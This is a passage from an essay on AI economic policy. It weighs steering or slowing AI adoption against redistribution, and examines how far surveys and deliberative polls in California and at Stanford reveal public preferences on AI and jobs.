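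*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) finds, in its model, that AI that can work autonomously leads to higher total output than AI that can't, but also makes labour incomes more unequal. A government that steered AI by restricting autonomous systems would therefore give up some growth for equality, much like one that raised taxes.

In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that the case for steering technology, rather than allowing the more productive technology and redistributing, depends on how well redistribution works. Steering is worth more where safety nets are less efficient, which implies a stronger case for it in the United States than in Denmark. As AI improves, the value of steering first rises, because technology increasingly threatens pay. Past a critical point it falls, because work has lost so much value that little pay is left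 to protect. The best policy then shifts towards redistribution, and steering aims more at human wellbeing than at workers' productivity.

Nobody knows how close that point is, so a government could spend years protecting jobs that AI will take anyway. Another difficulty is that the same model can assist or replace workers, depending on how a firm uses it. If workers' prospects depend on that use, as the American payroll data suggest, rules on how firms use AI may matter more than rules on what laboratories build.

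### Slowing down so that people can adjust

Korinek sees steering partly as a way to "buy time" for new institutions. A government can also buy time by slowing adoption.

In a hypothetical country with 100 workers, AI will eventually eliminate 20 jobs and add $1 million a year to output. Three workers a year retire or leave by choice, and firms don't replace them. If adoption takes four years, five jobs disappear each year, so firms have to lay off two people a year, or eight in total. If adoption takes ten years, only two jobs disappear each year and nobody has to be laid off. But if output rises evenly during adoption, the country produces $3 million less over the decade than it would with the faster schedule, or $375,000 for each layoff avoided.

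Paying those eight people their old salary of $60,000 for six years would cost $360,000 each. With these numbers, slowing down makes sense only if losing a job hurts people in ways that pay can't repair, or if the government wouldn't pay. Research on unemployment supports the first condition, and people's low expectations of new help support the second. The result also depends on the gain from AI, since slowing down would cost half as much if AI added only half as much output.

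The slower plan also hurts some people. When firms shrink by not replacing people who leave, workers who already have jobs keep them, but young people find fewer openings. A government that judged the policy only by the number of layoffs would miss this.

It would also need to know whether people were adjusting. Axios' *Business Brief* (2026) reported in June that California's Employment Development Department had begun collecting data to see which occupations were losing jobs to AI. Michael Bernick, a former head of the department, approved of studying the problem first because "we just don't know" the effects yet. The risk of waiting is that the data will show job losses only after they have happened.

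Countries may also hesitate to slow down alone. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, compare the AI race to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter settles for it only after losing faith in the others. Landemore and Tang conclude that countries need assurance more than coercion, through inspectors and a witness whom all sides trust.

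Their concern is safety, and the comparison fits jobs less well. If one country races ahead and loses control of an AI system, every country may suffer, so safety requires all countries to cooperate. The harm from layoffs is more local. A country that slows adoption in its clinics and insurance offices keeps much of the benefit of slowing down, whatever other countries do, though its exporters could lose business to foreign rivals that adopt AI faster.

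### What is a survey answer worth?

Choosing between these goals is partly a question of values, so the public has some claim to decide. People's consent also matters because they have to live with the result. Voters consent to many policies through elections, but in 2024 the main parties in the US, Germany and Italy said so little about AI that voters had hardly any chance to choose an approach to it. Surveys partly fill that gap.

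People also know things that economists don't, such as what losing a particular job would mean to them. Economic expertise doesn't settle whether a job guarantee is worth its cost, and this seems to be where economists and the public disagree. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, cite research showing that experts tend to be especially tolerant of risks from technology in their own field. They warn that if only the most knowledgeable people shape policy, those who see the most risk will have little influence.

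On the other side, the answers are hypothetical and shift with wording, and the same word can mean different things to different people. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed written answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how a chatbot should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some wanted sources, some expert opinions, and some the inclusion of unpopular views. Most respondents finished the whole survey in about 13 minutes, so Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat the answers as "top of mind" preferences. Similarly, one person may take "protecting workers" to mean retraining, and another a ban on layoffs.

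Respondents may also know little about AI, but it isn't clear how much their views would change with better information. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults in 2021 and found that people who expected more benefit from AI were more supportive of using it, but not more or less supportive of regulating it. Support for use and support for regulation were both linked to values such as egalitarianism and caution about risk. If this pattern still holds, telling people more about AI's gains might make them more supportive of its use without changing the rules they want. Similarly, in Magistro and colleagues' experiment, seeing the gains from automation made it seem fairer to people but didn't change their policy views.

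Even if most people accepted unfair AI systems for the sake of growth, that wouldn't justify the unfair treatment. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about AI systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and found that the risks are particularly acute for minorities.

Surveys also leave out some of the people the decision affects. If a country grows 2% a year instead of 2.5%, after 25 years it is nearly 12% poorer than it would have been. Most of the people who would live with that difference longest are too young to take part or not yet born. They might resent the lost income, or be grateful for a fairer or safer society. Nigerians, who are among the most hopeful about AI, would also have no say if Americans voted for a slowdown.

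Even a clear poll result can support opposite policies. In March 2026, seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One senator could cite this to support slowing AI adoption in offices. Another could cite it to support faster adoption, with a tax on the gains to pay displaced workers their old salary for three years. Both uses would be fair, because the poll measured only what people expect to happen. The senators disagree about whether money can make up for lost work. Other surveys don't settle that question, because most workers would give up their own job if they kept their full salary, but people prefer a society with guaranteed jobs.

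### Letting people hear the arguments first

Deliberative polling is one response to the complaint that people answer polls without thinking. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the method, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Researchers poll a random, representative sample and give participants balanced briefing materials. Participants discuss the issue in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then answer the same poll again. The second result estimates what the public would think if it had time to consider the issue. On complex policy questions, the process can also bring political opponents closer together.

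California has tried a looser version on AI and work. In May 2026 the state invited every resident to answer questions about AI in their jobs and its effect on the economy, and to suggest government action. A smaller group, meant to reflect the state's workforce, would then discuss the ideas and look for agreement (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026). Engaged California's *What we heard* reports over 2,700 participants in total.

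The results came out in October. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes that participants backed most. They wanted AI companies to answer for the damage they do, safeguards for communities and nature against AI's use of resources, and rules on where and how people can use AI safely. The exercise was about work, but none of these themes mentions jobs or pay, though some participants may count layoffs as a harm. The themes also fit laws that Governor Gavin Newsom already promotes, and his office made the announcement.

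These results are a weak guide to what Californians in general would conclude, because the participants volunteered. The state planned to draw the discussion groups by lottery, but only from people who had expressed interest, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*. People angry about AI were probably more likely to sign up. The governor's announcement gives no percentages and doesn't compare opinions before and after the discussions, so it doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind.

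Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* had a better design for detecting whether discussion changed people's views. In October 2025, it brought together 202 people from across the US and 52 from Colorado, and compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 to separate the effect of discussion from that of a month of news. The topics included AI in the workplace, but the proposals came from a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people, so the event didn't ask participants to weigh growth against jobs.

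The result of a deliberative poll on the trade-off between AI-driven growth and inequality or disruption would depend heavily on its briefing. Estimates of AI's effect on growth run from barely noticeable (Acemoglu) to explosive (Korinek), and organisers who presented only one of these would largely decide the outcome. They could instead ask participants what they would want under each forecast, and the government could apply the answer that fits as the evidence comes in. The choice of sponsor matters too. According to Stanford FSI, Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and other companies were involved in a November 2025 forum on AI agents for 503 people in the US and India, and these companies have an interest in which questions people discuss.

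Deliberation also has a problem like that of the Kaldor-Hicks test, because both rely on a hypothetical. The test shows what winners could pay losers, and a deliberative poll shows what the public would want if it were better informed. Most people haven't read the briefing and may not feel bound by the conclusions of 200 strangers, just as a laid-off clerk doesn't feel compensated by money she never received. Governments can reduce this problem by publishing the arguments and putting the result to a vote, but then the less-informed majority decides.

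Some campaigners want to include other countries. Citizens' Track on AI is pressing for citizens' assemblies to become part of international AI governance. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity, independent of both AI companies and national governments, to help set the pace of the most capable AI. This assembly would give Nigerians and Indians a say in a decision that Washington and Beijing now dominate. But it could not tax or inspect anyone, so its influence would depend on whether governments would be embarrassed to ignore it.
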